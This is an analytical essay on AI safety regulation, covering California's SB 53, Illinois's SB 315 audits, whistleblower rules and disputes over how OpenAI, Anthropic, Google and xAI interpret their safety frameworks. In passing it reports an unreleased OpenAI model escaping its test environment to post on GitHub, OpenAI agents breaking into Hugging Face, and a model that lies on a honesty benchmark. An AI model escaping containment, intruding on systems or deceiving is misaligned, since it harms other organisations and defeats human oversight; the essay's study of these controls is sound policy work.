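On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, meaning behaviour that could defeat another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development to keep models from getting around a company's internal controls. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes both requests.

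The first request would require developers to look for such incidents, but the quoted wording doesn't mention reporting them to the state. Hugging Face's chief executive had asked for mandatory disclosure eighteen days earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI's definition also fits its own best-known incident rather closely. In another case that month, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub. As far as is known, that model didn't obtain confidential information, so the definition might not cover it, although a developer would surely want to know that its model had escaped.

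Accounts differ on whether the request reverses OpenAI's position on SB 53. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, writes that it lobbied against SB 53 as well. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* instead describes a change of emphasis, because OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom asked him to align state rules with federal and international ones and never named the bill.

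Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Fortune that the new duties could shield OpenAI from smaller competitors, which can't absorb the cost as easily. He also thought the protections might be needed. The concern about competitors is modest as long as the duties apply only to developers above SB 53's revenue threshold. It would be more serious if they applied to every frontier developer, and OpenAI's short proposal leaves unclear which developers they would cover.

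OpenAI made its proposal ten days before the legislative session ended, and legislators don't seem to have adopted it. The two AI safety laws that Newsom signed in September concern evaluators. In November, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment still listed better information about serious incidents among California's unfinished tasks. The Legislature can return to the question in 2027.

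### California sues under older laws

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September without waiting for an amendment, then issued a subpoena that also covered other incidents. The same month, he and a bipartisan group of attorneys general urged Congress to regulate large AI models, as CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports. On 16 November, he sued OpenAI in San Francisco.

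Press accounts describe claims by California against OpenAI under general law instead of SB 53. According to Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, one claim is that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices. Another is that its conduct is a public nuisance, roughly an unreasonable interference with public safety or other common rights. The state wants civil penalties, a court order to change how OpenAI operates, and any profits from the risky practices. SB 53 permits such claims because it leaves developers' duties under other laws intact.

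California doesn't have to show in its lawsuit that anyone was injured, the point on which the reporting duty failed. Its argument still resembles one about reasonable care. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), because he says OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. He also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety, which might be easier to prove because the court can compare the company's statements with its records.

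OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The company also pointed to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. The first part of this reply is close to the tug owner's defence. Anthropic and Meta did disclose similar incidents, but this could equally mean that the problem is hard to prevent or that all three companies tested dangerous models in environments that weren't secure enough. A judge may have to decide which explanation is better if the case goes to trial, but a settlement could end it without a ruling on how a careful developer should run such tests.

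## Who decides what a policy means and when it may be weakened

A company that writes its own safety policy is the first to interpret it, usually while preparing to release a model. In February 2026, OpenAI released a model without safeguards that its policy seemed to require, and said the wording had been unclear. Later that month, Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause development if it couldn't make its models safe enough. Enforcing a policy achieves little if the company can decide what it means or rewrite it before it becomes inconvenient.

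### OpenAI's first "High" cyber model

OpenAI had about two months' warning. In December 2025, it reported that its models' scores on a set of hacking exercises had risen from 27 percent in August to 76 percent in November. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI was now planning as though each new model could reach the "High" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework.

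On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Sam Altman called it the company's first model to hit "high" for cybersecurity, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), was less definite. OpenAI had no firm evidence that the model was that capable, but couldn't rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's tests. These use competition puzzles, flaws in real web applications and attacks on a simulated network. The previous version, GPT-5.2-Codex, hadn't been consistent enough to qualify.

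A High rating calls for safeguards against misuse by customers, and OpenAI had several. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations and made some users prove their identity. But the dispute was about the danger that a model used inside OpenAI might get around the company's controls. For High cyber capability, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also requires safeguards "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment".

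OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model, but not in real time, so the monitoring couldn't stop the model while it was acting. The company conceded that this wouldn't be adequate for a Safeguards Report, the document in which it argues that its safeguards are sufficient. In a note to the same passage, it wrote that it had "recently realized" its policy's wording was ambiguous. It had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which is roughly the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. It promised to clarify this in future versions.

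Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by breaking its own policy. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The spokesperson said that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown long-range autonomy on substitute tests and that internal experts had confirmed this. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't be sure, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

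### Two readings of one table

The disputed requirement is in a table. In shortened form, the entry for High cyber capability looks like this:

| Capability | Associated risk | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | More and larger cyberattacks; "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model that bypasses OpenAI's controls | Security controls; safeguards against misuse; safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment |

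The condition about autonomy appears in the risk column. The safeguards column, where someone would look to find out what OpenAI has to do, has no exception for models that lack autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". He isn't a neutral reader, since an analysis for the California Assembly lists Encode, under its earlier name, as a sponsor of SB 53.

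OpenAI interprets the safeguards as a response to the risk described alongside them. A model that can't act for long without direction is unlikely to sabotage the company, so safeguards against sabotage would protect against very little. It would be sensible for a policy to work this way, but it isn't clear that OpenAI's published policy does.

Another entry in the Preparedness Framework partly supports both sides. It lists long-range autonomy among the capabilities OpenAI is still studying, with a "potential response" of requiring a misalignment safeguards report for any model rated High in any category. If that entry already covers High models with autonomy, the separate cyber requirement adds little on OpenAI's reading. But taken literally, the entry would require a report for every High model, including those that OpenAI had treated as High for biology since July 2025. OpenAI probably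 meant it only for models with long-range autonomy but didn't say so, and may have been just as careless in the cyber entry. The wording favors the critics, though less than Calvin suggests.

A bigger weakness in OpenAI's defence is that the company used inconsistent standards of evidence. It treated the model as High in cyber capability because it couldn't rule that out, but as lacking autonomy because its tests hadn't shown any, even though it admitted that it had no robust tests for autonomy. The two abilities also overlap. A model can reach High by automating a whole cyberattack, and OpenAI's own example of long-range autonomy is a cyberattack that no human directs. If OpenAI can't rule out automated attacks, it will struggle to rule out autonomy, even if its definition of autonomy also includes deceiving people when an attack requires it.

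The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model before release and found that it was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. The centre's experts were using the model and may have guided it, so this doesn't prove autonomy either.

OpenAI could have avoided the argument about wording. An appendix to the Preparedness Framework accepts a lack of autonomous capability as one possible reason for considering a model safe, so the company could have agreed that the requirement applied and made that case in a Safeguards Report. Critics could then have argued about the evidence. OpenAI could also have amended the clause in December, when it was already planning for a High model. SB 53 would have allowed the change, so OpenAI's failure to make it suggests that the company overlooked the problem rather than planned to exploit it.

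### Which document California could enforce

The accusation assumes that the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's legal framework under SB 53 in February, which is likely but not certain. The law had required a published framework since 1 January, and OpenAI didn't publish its current one, the Frontier Governance Framework, until 28 May. If the Preparedness Framework wasn't its legal framework in February, OpenAI needed to have published another one. In its reported reply to the Midas Project, OpenAI defended its reading of the Preparedness Framework and didn't argue that California had no power to enforce it. But the Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, five months before Newsom signed the law, so OpenAI couldn't have designated it as its legal framework in the text.

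The Frontier Governance Framework doesn't repeat the disputed clause, so California has had little power to enforce that clause since May. Fortune (2026) reported that in July, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, some experts again questioned whether the company had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards for internal use.

### Who could settle the dispute

OpenAI made the first decision itself. Its Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, its leadership can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. Gallagher points out in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that no independent body can resolve such a dispute before a model is released.

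After release, the Midas Project can complain, but only the Attorney General can sue under SB 53. In February, the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. According to press accounts, the office's November lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack relies on general law rather than SB 53, so it probably won't establish what the cyber clause meant.

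A judge who did have to interpret the clause could draw on contract law. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, because that party could have been clearer. OpenAI's lawyers would answer that a framework isn't a contract, and that courts are reluctant to punish anyone for breaking an unclear rule. But that reluctance mostly protects people from rules that someone else wrote, and OpenAI wrote its own framework.

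Federal agencies raise a similar problem when they interpret their own regulations. American courts long deferred to an agency's reading of an ambiguous regulation, and critics objected that this rewarded vague drafting. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court kept the deference but narrowed it. Judges must first try to resolve the ambiguity themselves, and they should not defer to a reading that an agency adopted to defend its past actions. If a court applied the same approach to safety frameworks, OpenAI would have been in a stronger position by publishing its interpretation before it released the model instead of on the same day.

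SB 53's exception for honest mistakes might not help OpenAI much either. It could defeat a claim that OpenAI had misled the public about following its policy, but it doesn't clearly excuse a failure to follow the policy. The state might spend more on such a case than it recovered in fines, but other developers would learn how courts read these policies.

### Similar disputes at Google and xAI

Gallagher, who presents the Midas Project's findings, describes similar cases at two other companies. In February 2026, Google released an update of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's policy requires new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson first said the existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied, and later that Google had run additional ones.

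xAI's policy of August 2025 barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. One week later, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent. It argued that the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. So even a precise number didn't prevent a dispute, because xAI could still argue about which models the number covered.

All three companies chose the reading that let them release the model. But the Midas Project looks for violations, so its cases can't show how often companies choose caution when they are unsure. OpenAI did so when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High capability without proof that the model had reached that level.

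Gallagher would have someone other than the companies write the standards. In American accounting, an independent board writes the rules and a federal agency oversees the board. For AI, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed that governments define the outcomes they want and license private bodies to work out the methods. Such a body could also rule on unclear wording before a release, a power nobody has under SB 53.

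### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. The version of 24 February 2026 no longer contains that language.

The promise was never absolute. GovAI explains that the original 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was heading for imminent global catastrophe. The next version extended this exception to any rival that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many people still thought the promise was binding, and GovAI faults Anthropic for not correcting them.

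| Subject | Earlier versions | Version of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | An implied pause, with an exception if rivals were less careful | No promise to pause |
| Protecting model weights from hostile states | A commitment for more capable models | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| First threshold for automated AI research | A model that can do an entry-level researcher's work | A model that can compress two years of AI progress into one |
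| Overall risk | Reports on individual models | A risk report every three to six months, also covering some internal models |
| Plans for better safeguards | Broad standards for future models | Specific public goals, which aren't binding |

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's more effective ones if the cost is comparable. If it justifies going ahead partly by comparing its risks with its rivals' risks, its board and the trust that helps govern the company must approve the risk report.

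Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one careful company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

The argument depends on how much a pause would change what the other developers do. Suppose each of three developers has an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, for a total risk of about 5.9 percent. If one pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls to about 4 percent. The pause would increase the total risk only if it raised the risk at each of the other two above about 3 percent, or about 2.5 percent if the company that paused had a risk of only 1 percent. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Anthropic still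 has to assume that its absence would make its rivals considerably more dangerous, and any developer that thinks of itself as the careful one can make the same argument.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, gave another reason. He said the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. OpenAI faced a similar incentive in February, because a finding of long-range autonomy would have required the missing safeguards even under OpenAI's own reading of its policy.

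GovAI first reacted negatively to the revision but came to see it more favourably. It thinks Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, since admitting to high risk in a report will provoke a weaker reaction than breaking a promise to pause. But GovAI had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. Under the old exception, the company could have continued by arguing that the extra risk was small, even when it wasn't. GovAI considers it better to change the policy openly than to use the exception in that way.

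They also criticise Anthropic for setting its own goals and judging its own progress, with outside review of its risk reports only in narrow circumstances. They argue that it could have made firmer promises about things within its control, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, and that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation. Anthropic's legislative proposal of June 2026 partly answers the last criticism.

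GovAI is right that a promise is worth little if nobody expects the company to keep it. But the old promise gave employees and critics a fixed point at which to object. Under the new policy, they have to dispute the company's overall judgement of risk, which is harder to do from outside.

### Whether SB 53 would have prevented the change

SB 53 didn't apply to the revision, because the Responsible Scaling Policy was voluntary and Anthropic had a separate compliance framework. The law wouldn't have prevented the same change to the compliance framework either. Suppose the invented developer's compliance framework promises to stop development if its model succeeds in half of its attempted break-ins, and in May the model succeeds in 55 out of 100. The developer can publish a framework without the promise, continue development, and justify the change within 30 days by saying that its rivals haven't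 paused. If it continued development for two months before removing the promise, it would have broken its framework, but the state would have to find out when the test took place to show this.

The explanation does have to be honest. If the developer cited new research but its executives had discussed only the launch date in their emails, the Attorney General could probably sue over a misleading statement. SB 53 can therefore make a company give its real reason for weakening a promise, and some companies might keep the promise to avoid that embarrassment.

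In Europe, the AI Act would still require the developer to reduce the risk, whatever its policy now contained.

Inside a company, lawyers may have a large say in such changes. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the Frontier Governance Framework and helps determine which updates are needed. Material changes go to a board committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", but the framework doesn't mention a right to veto them.

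### Whether enforceable promises become vaguer

Many critics suspect that companies avoid firm promises in documents a state can enforce. Gallagher calls Anthropic's compliance framework "significantly thinner" than its voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached. But the two documents differ in purpose as well as legal force, so comparing them can't show why the framework would be thinner.

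OpenAI's promises about outside experts are a better test because the company has rewritten them over several years. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI promised audits by independent third parties.

| Document | Date | Outside experts | Who can act on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework, first version | December 2023 | Independent third parties will audit the results of evaluations | Nobody |
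| Preparedness Framework, second version | April 2025 | Third parties will evaluate a model if OpenAI thinks the deployment warrants it | At first nobody; probably California from January to May 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | Independent evaluators must test each new model, with exceptions | The AI Office, through the AI Act |
| Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" | California |

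OpenAI weakened this promise most in April 2025, when neither the old nor the new version was legally enforceable. Fear of fines can't easily explain the change, unless the company was already preparing for laws still under debate. The later change to "may solicit" was smaller.

Still, the wording of the Frontier Governance Framework is odd, because OpenAI has signed the EU Code, which commits it to independent evaluation in Europe. The framework, which California enforces, says only that OpenAI "may" use outside evaluators. That word is accurate because the Code allows exceptions, and the framework is a short summary that has to serve several laws. But OpenAI could have written that it will use outside evaluators unless an exception applies. One plausible reason it didn't is to avoid liability in California. The public can at least learn afterwards what part outside evaluators played, from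 the reports that SB 53 requires on new models.

Other cases suggest that the law matters less. Anthropic dropped its pause promise from a policy that no state could enforce, so competition can weaken a promise even when there is no threat of fines. Fear of fines might explain why xAI removed the promised numerical thresholds from its framework in June 2026, but it doesn't explain why xAI had announced them in a document California could enforce.

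Researchers could test the claim by collecting every version of these documents since 2023 and marking each promise as firm or optional, and as measurable or not. The documents would have to date from well before SB 53 passed, because companies may write with a future law in mind. The same companies' voluntary policies could serve as a comparison group. Suppose the share of firm promises fell from 60 to 40 percent in documents that became enforceable, but only from 60 to 50 percent in voluntary ones. A general trend would then seem to account for about half of the 20-point fall, and enforceability might explain the other half.

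The researchers would also have to track each promise across documents, because a company may move a firm promise into its voluntary policy instead of dropping it. With only about a dozen companies to study, even a careful comparison would leave some doubt.

New York's requirement for more detailed frameworks takes effect on 1 January 2027, and companies' responses will provide further evidence of why they were vague under SB 53. If they make firm, measurable promises, the vagueness was partly a result of how little detail California required. If they add long descriptions but still promise little, fear of enforcement becomes a more likely explanation.

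## Checks that keep a policy in line with the law

A large developer may have a voluntary policy, a compliance framework and a separate framework for the EU, and these texts can become inconsistent by accident. A safety team might revise a threshold and forget that the company's lawyers put the old figure in a document that California can enforce.

A company has a good reason to keep its policy in line with the law, since it would pay the fine for a breach, but it also has a reason to keep quiet about any breach it discovers. California leaves most of the checking to the companies and their employees, while Illinois will require an outside audit from 2028.

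### OpenAI's procedure for changing its framework

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, heads of safety systems and preparedness, chief information security officer and general counsel are among those who can propose changes to its compliance framework, the Frontier Governance Framework. The legal department runs the process. Lawyers are well placed to notice a new statute or a missed deadline, but they depend on the safety staff to tell them when a test no longer measures anything useful.

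A board committee and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversee material changes to the company's safety policy, but OpenAI doesn't specify whether they see a change before or after it takes effect. OpenAI promises to record each change and the reasons for it in a changelog and publish them within 30 days, the same deadline that SB 53 sets.

OpenAI also promises to assess the whole framework at least once every 12 months, counting from the dates SB 53 and the EU Code took effect. The first assessment for SB 53 is therefore due by 1 January 2027. The legal department considers new laws, changes in what models can do, better safeguards and incidents at other companies.

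OpenAI promises to write and carry out a remediation plan if it finds that it hasn't followed the EU Code, but it makes no such promise for SB 53. It gives no reason for the difference, but a written plan to repair a breach would be useful evidence for California's Attorney General.

This procedure doesn't cover changes to the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's voluntary policy, but OpenAI commits to keeping the compliance framework "up to date with OpenAI's policies and procedures" on SB 53 and the Code. If the Preparedness Framework counts as one of those policies, OpenAI has promised to keep the two documents consistent, and California could seek a fine if it broke that promise.

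An internal check can be fast, because staff can see every document and test result before a release. But the executives who want to release a model may also help decide whether its test results matter. Outsiders learn only about the changes a company makes to its framework, so they don't know which staff proposals its executives rejected.

### What the Illinois auditor will check

Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without strong outside verification, California might enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. Illinois addressed the same problem by requiring large developers to undergo a yearly audit, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

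The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, sets these terms:

| Subject | What SB 315 requires |
|---|---|
| Independence | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result |
| Competence | The auditor must have experience employing or hiring experts in frontier model safety |
| Access | All materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents |
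| Security | The developer may restrict note-taking and copying, or make the auditor work on its premises |
| Report | Whether the developer substantially complied, any material deviations and the reasons for them, and a detailed assessment of its internal controls |
| Publication | A summary and a redacted copy of the report on the developer's website within 30 days of receiving it |

A developer that fails to obtain an audit breaks the law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

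The right to see internal records is the most valuable part of an Illinois audit. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), even the best outside assessments of AI lack features that are standard in older industries, such as independent auditors who make extensive use of non-public information. An Illinois auditor could check a developer's promise of two weeks of testing against the testers' logs. The auditor could also find out whether the executive in charge of safety has any real authority, because the assessment of internal controls must cover how the company empowers senior staff.

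*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits to continuous verification that can withstand deception. A yearly review of records would probably be near the bottom of that scale. The auditor usually arrives after the model's release, and SB 315 doesn't expressly grant access to the models.

Incident reporting may also fall outside the audit. The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of SB 315, which covers frameworks, public reports and misleading statements. The deadlines for reporting incidents are in Section 15. But a framework has to describe how the developer responds to incidents, so the auditor could still check whether the developer followed it.

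State officials may see less than the auditor does. The developer sends them a redacted copy, and the Act gives them access to the report on request "with redactions". But the Act also exempts from public disclosure any unredacted report that officials hold, so legislators apparently expected them to obtain one somehow. The Attorney General may have to sue to find out what a developer redacted.

### How a weak policy can pass

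METR points out that Illinois's SB 315 directs auditors to assess only whether a developer substantially complied with the Act's requirements, not whether a model is safe. Mondaq describes the audits more broadly, as examining "model risks and mitigations", which makes them sound like safety inspections.

The hypothetical developer from earlier sections promised to test its filter for two weeks. If its testers stopped after ten days, the auditor would probably report a material deviation, and the developer would have to publish that finding. A rival that promised only "appropriate testing" and spent two days on it could get a clean report. Anyone comparing only the reports would conclude that the rival was more careful.

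Financial audits have the same limitation. An auditor can confirm that a company's accounts are accurate without thinking its shares are a good investment, and most investors understand the difference. People who read the first AI audits may not, especially if companies advertise a clean report as proof that their models are safe.

If a framework leaves out one of the ten required topics, or contains no protocols at all, the auditor can report that it doesn't meet the statute. But the report's recommendations only have to cover how the developer can comply better, so an auditor who thinks a threshold is dangerously high has no duty to mention it.

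Anthropic has proposed a stronger review, according to *SB 813* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a June draft of that bill. Anthropic wants the law to require independent evaluators who can examine a developer's most capable models and question its staff. The evaluator would publish a review of the developer's risk report, stating how rigorous the report is and whether the evaluator disagrees with its main claims. This would expose a bad threshold, but a critical review would not by itself make the developer change it.

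### California's auditor registry and voluntary verifiers

Governor Newsom signed California's two laws on AI evaluators on 9 September 2026. One of them, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors. According to the bill's digest, as published by CalMatters, the bill bars auditors from negotiating for a job with a company they are auditing, and from auditing a company when they have interests that could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. It also protects whistleblowers inside audit firms. The state can remove an auditor that breaks these rules and refer the case to the Attorney General.

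SB 315 relies mostly on auditors' own disclosures to reveal whether they are compromised. The registry can expose a compromised auditor, but not a developer that breaks its own framework.

SB 813 creates a type of auditor called an independent verification organisation. Its enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines these organisations by their expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and in choosing how to assess them. They could therefore judge the substance of a safety policy, which the Illinois auditor doesn't have to do. But no developer has to hire one, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the law a voluntary framework.

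In the version of the bill that the Assembly committee analysed, a seven-member commission would have published minimum standards and more demanding "advanced" ones, which would have included criteria for whether a model's level of risk was appropriate. Legislators removed this more ambitious plan before passing the bill. The enacted law gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for the verifiers, but doesn't require it to set standards for the models they verify.

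A developer might still want a verifier's approval because it could help in court. Under SB 813, an audit against a standard identified through the law is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm, so a developer that had passed one could use it to argue that it took reasonable care. But a developer that expects to do badly can skip the audit, so the companies that volunteer may be the ones that least need checking.

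### Reports by employees

An employee can notice a broken promise on the day it happens. SB 53 gives special protection to employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate if they have reasonable cause to believe one of two things:

1. the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk
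2. the developer has violated SB 53

The second ground is easier to use because a tester who knows that the company promised two weeks and allowed ten days doesn't have to predict a catastrophe. METR adds that an older California law protects all employees who report a violation to the government, so an engineer outside the safety team is also covered.

Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and share reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses a director, the company may withhold it from that director.

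An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee proves that their report contributed to the company's decision, the company has to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have made the same decision anyway. This greatly helps whistleblowers, because companies can nearly always find another reason to dismiss someone.

Illinois has similar rules and adds its emergency management agency as a recipient of reports. Another Illinois provision protects good-faith reports of violations without naming who may receive them, so METR thinks it may cover disclosures to the press. New York's RAISE Act lacks such protections. In Europe, signatories of the Code promise to tell their workers about their whistleblower policy every year.

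These channels work only if employees know what the company promised. A tester may follow the safety team's working documents for years without opening the compliance framework. If a company lawfully weakens its policy, employees also have no violation to report. They can report the change only if they believe it creates a danger serious enough to qualify under the first ground.

### One threshold in two documents

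The hypothetical developer's voluntary policy and compliance framework both require a filter if a model succeeds in more than one in five attempted break-ins. On 3 April 2028, the safety team raises the threshold in the voluntary policy to one in two, but nobody updates the framework. The developer hasn't broken any of the three state laws yet, because they don't require the two documents to match and SB 53's duty to justify changes applies only to the framework.

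On 1 June, the company releases a model that succeeds in 35 out of 100 attempts. Staff use the new threshold and leave out the filter, which breaks the company's compliance framework. Several people could discover the breach.

| Who could notice | When | Why they might miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The legal department | 3 April | The safety team doesn't send it changes to the voluntary policy |
| Journalists and researchers | 3 April, if both documents are public; otherwise 1 June | The release report doesn't give the test score |
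| An employee | 1 June | The employee doesn't know that the framework still has the old threshold |
| The EU's AI Office, if the developer signed the Code | Around 1 June, when it receives the model report | It doesn't compare the report with the framework |
| Staff who carry out the yearly framework review | By the end of 2028 | They ask whether the text is adequate, not whether anyone followed it |
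| The Illinois auditor | Late 2028 | The auditor examines only a sample of releases |
| A verifier under SB 813 | Only if the developer hires one | The developer doesn't hire one |

If the Illinois auditor delivers the audit report on 15 December, the developer has until 14 January 2029 to publish it. By then, the model would have been available without its filter for seven and a half months. An employee who made a report through the internal channel on 5 June would get an update within a month, and the directors should hear of that report by early September. A report to the Attorney General could start an investigation sooner, and the AI Office can demand information at any time.

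The developer may also have made a misleading statement if it announced in June that it was following its framework. It could argue that this was an honest mistake, but a court may not think it reasonable for a company to announce this without comparing its own two documents.

If the lawyers notice the mismatch in April, they could restore the old threshold in the voluntary policy. Or they could raise the framework's threshold to match the policy and publish a justification within 30 days. With the second option, the June release would comply with the three state laws and the Illinois auditor would have nothing to report, though the AI Office could still object under the AI Act. The public would also still be using a model without a filter, even though the consistency checks had made the two documents agree.

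The auditor may also have to interpret unclear promises. An auditor reviewing OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex would have had to decide whether the policy required the disputed safeguards. The auditor's opinion wouldn't bind a court, but it would come from someone who had seen the internal evidence and hadn't written the policy.

### Keeping the law itself up to date

Statutes can also become outdated as the technology changes, or inconsistent with one another. SB 53 therefore requires California's Department of Technology to recommend every year whether to change the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department must consider similar thresholds in international standards and federal law, and follow a federal definition where that fits SB 53's purposes.

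The law must aim for definitions that companies can apply before they train a model and that outsiders can verify. Those aims can conflict with accuracy. A threshold based on training compute is fairly easy for a company to apply in advance, but it can miss small models that are dangerous, and outsiders often have to guess how much compute a company used. A threshold based on dangerous abilities would be more accurate, but the company wouldn't know whether the law applied until it had tested the model.

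The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, so the review has probably not changed anything yet. In November 2026, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues still listed which companies such policies should cover as one of the choices California faces in implementing the law. The department can only advise. If legislators adopted its advice in an ordinary bill in 2027, the new definitions would usually take effect in January 2028.

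SB 53 also addresses overlap between state and federal law by letting developers follow federal incident-reporting rules that the state has designated, instead of the state's own. The state must withdraw the designation if the federal rules later become too weak.

Illinois's version is broader: following a designated federal text can count as compliance with all of SB 315, so the text must also require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. The White House accord wouldn't qualify because none of its four points requires incident reports, even though its signatories promise to work with an outside auditor.

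The two states have probably had little to designate so far, because Congress has imposed no incident-reporting duties on frontier developers. A federal agency could give them something to designate by issuing suitable guidance, which wouldn't require Congress to act. Developers would then have one set of reporting rules instead of several.

### Scarce auditors, conflicts of interest and cost

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the draft of AB 1405 because the field has no objective standards for judging auditors. Its representative Laura Bennett told legislators that a registry without such standards "will breed distrust", Citizen Portal reports. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, testified that businesses couldn't work without audited financial statements and that registered auditors could create similar public confidence in AI.

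Bennett is right that a name on a registry proves little if nobody has agreed on what a good audit is, but a profession is unlikely to develop standards before it has clients. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start gives the field about a year and a half to prepare. Only a few companies will need an audit, and much of the work will be comparing their records with their promises, which ordinary audit firms can do with some expert help.

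California's criteria for verifiers are due on 1 January 2028, the day the Illinois audit duty begins, so developers may have to choose their first auditors before California has designated any verifiers.

Conflicts of interest are harder to solve. In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and an auditor who wants the contract again next year has a reason to be lenient. Arthur Andersen approved accounts for the energy company Enron that turned out to be badly wrong. In 2000, it earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and about $27 million from other work for the company. Congress then barred auditors from selling many other services to the public companies they audit, required them to rotate the partners in charge and created a board to inspect their work.

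SB 315's ban on financial interests may cover some consulting contracts, but the law doesn't require developers to change auditors periodically or create an inspector to oversee auditors. California's AB 1405 comes closer because the state can investigate auditors. A state could go further by choosing the auditor itself and charging the developer for the audit. This would remove the auditor's incentive to please the developer, but the state would need officials who can tell good auditors from bad ones.

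METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows that a conflict of interest can arise even without a fee. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the work used about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI supplied free. METR also used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. METR may have had few practical alternatives, but an investigator that needs the company's credits and models is in a weak position if the company stops cooperating.

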